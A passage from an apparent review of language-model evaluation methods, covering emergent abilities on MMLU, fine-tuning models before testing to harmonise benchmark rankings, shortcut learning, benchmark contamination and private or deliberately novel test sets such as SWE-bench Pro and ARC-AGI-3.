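A zero-shot test that lists the options should be just as sensitive to practice, since it gives an unprepared model even less help than a test with five solved examples. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options avoids much of this problem, but it favors answers that sound likely regardless of the question, as Gopher's results with the questions left out showed.

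### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then improve sharply. Such jumps make it hard to predict what a larger model can do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models in stages and measured the scale at which their MMLU scores began to rise above chance.

Without task training, this happened at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 training examples, it took 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-third as many. The scores also became more predictable. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the number of operations explained 63 percent of the variation before task training and 95 percent afterwards.

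Unfamiliarity with the task explains the jump on MMLU better than the scoring does. Other researchers had attributed emergence to scoring by accuracy, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, but the jump remained with the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each option. The smaller models seem to have had some relevant knowledge that they couldn't express by choosing between listed options. A zero-shot score at chance level is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

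### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They first tested each model zero-shot. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set and tested that copy. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

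The researchers wanted to know whether different benchmarks rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ. If two benchmarks put S pairs of models in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (S − D) / (S + D).

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average was 0.52 in zero-shot testing and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks thus ranked about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88 percent afterwards, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so the zero-shot rankings had differed considerably even between tests of similar skills.

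Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and two other websites. They used only text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The fine-tuned rankings therefore seem to reflect a general quality of the models, which the researchers call potential, and not just accidents of the fine-tuning.

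### Comparing models or measuring an ability

This remedy conflicts with the reason for zero-shot testing. Linzen didn't want models to train on a benchmark's training set, because they could learn its cues. Zhang and colleagues train every model on the training set of each benchmark, and their benchmarks include MultiNLI, HellaSwag and the Quora questions, which all have well-known shortcuts. Utama and colleagues found that training on MultiNLI made RoBERTa worse on HANS.

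Equal training can teach all the models the same shortcut. If two models learn to answer from the same cue word, they will get the same score. The comparison is fair, even though neither model has the intended ability.

The better agreement between rankings doesn't rule this out. Different benchmarks have different cues, so a model that ranks high on most of them must be good at something general. That could be understanding language or learning quickly from examples, including from any cues in them. Testing the fine-tuned models on challenge sets would help to separate these explanations. The ordinary test items aren't enough, since McCoy's 100 copies of BERT had almost the same scores on MultiNLI but very different scores on part of HANS.

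A zero-shot ranking can be a poor guide to how well models will do after training, so someone choosing a model to adapt to a task needs to test it after training. But someone who wants to know whether a model can already draw valid inferences shouldn't first train it on a dataset that rewards shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend using both kinds of test, with tests after training measuring a model's potential and zero-shot tests measuring its readiness for use.

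Unequal preparation is also less of a problem for measuring an ability than for comparing models. A person who has practiced arithmetic can do arithmetic, and practice makes a model's score misleading only if the model learned answers or cues instead of the skill. Practice matters more for the question Talmor and colleagues asked, which was what a model learns just from predicting words. A zero-shot test can't answer that question if the pretraining text contains thousands of exercises.

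The original adjustment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues is closer to Linzen's proposal than the later version. Linzen accepted that a model may have to learn the task from a separate dataset, and the practice questions for MMLU came from other benchmarks. A model couldn't learn MMLU's own peculiarities from them, but it could learn cues that multiple-choice tests share. Practice on the same questions also closed the gap on HellaSwag. So it may be possible to give all models the same practice on separate data and then test them on items produced in a different way. Neither paper tests whether this would prevent shortcuts.

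Fine-tuning also makes each test more expensive, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Many newer benchmarks have no training set at all. Zhang and colleagues want future benchmarks to include one, while Linzen would rather do without large training sets, as would Schwartz and Stanovsky.

### New and private test sets

The simplest protection against contamination is to use test items that the model can't have seen. Emami and colleagues built KnowRef-60K from Reddit comments, which were not part of BERT's or RoBERTa's training data. The models were about equally accurate on sentences with and without a match in their training data. But this protection ends once a developer trains a model on the same source.

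In its audit, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. According to a later OpenAI post, the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The rise could be real progress, but OpenAI decided to audit SWE-bench Pro too. It also wants experts to write more tests privately.

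The makers of ARC-AGI-1 used private puzzles from early on. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), 800 of the 1,000 puzzles are public and 100 are "semi-private", meaning the organizers use them to test commercial models and so have to send them to the companies' servers. The last 100 are fully private, and the organizers report the best scores only on these.

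*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) concludes that keeping the test puzzles secret is not enough, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. If the private puzzles follow the same distribution as the public ones, the model will have trained on puzzles very close to them. Random splits have the same problem, since their test items share the regularities of the training data.

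The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is some reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colors, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's color code. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much practice the model had or how much that practice raised its score.

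*ARC-AGI-3* therefore recommends making private test items deliberately different from anything public, and the foundation did this for its new benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. To check that two games are different enough, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If the separate programs have 400 and 600 lines and a joint one needs 500, the games are probably too similar.

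Scores on the public games call for the same caution as scores on other public benchmarks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games, but says they apply only to the public set. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the models, but two of the models were released after the games and could have recognized them by how they look or behave.

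If a model does worse on a deliberately different test set than on the public set, its shortcuts may have failed, or the new items may be harder. Testing people on both sets helps to distinguish these explanations, as it did for contrast sets. People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which at least shows that none of them is impossible.

Keeping test items private also doesn't make up for differences in how much models have practiced the task. A private multiple-choice exam would still favor models that have had more training in multiple choice. Outsiders also can't search private items for artifacts with partial-input baselines or similar checks, so the test's makers would have to do this themselves, for example by cross-validation on the test items, and publish the results.
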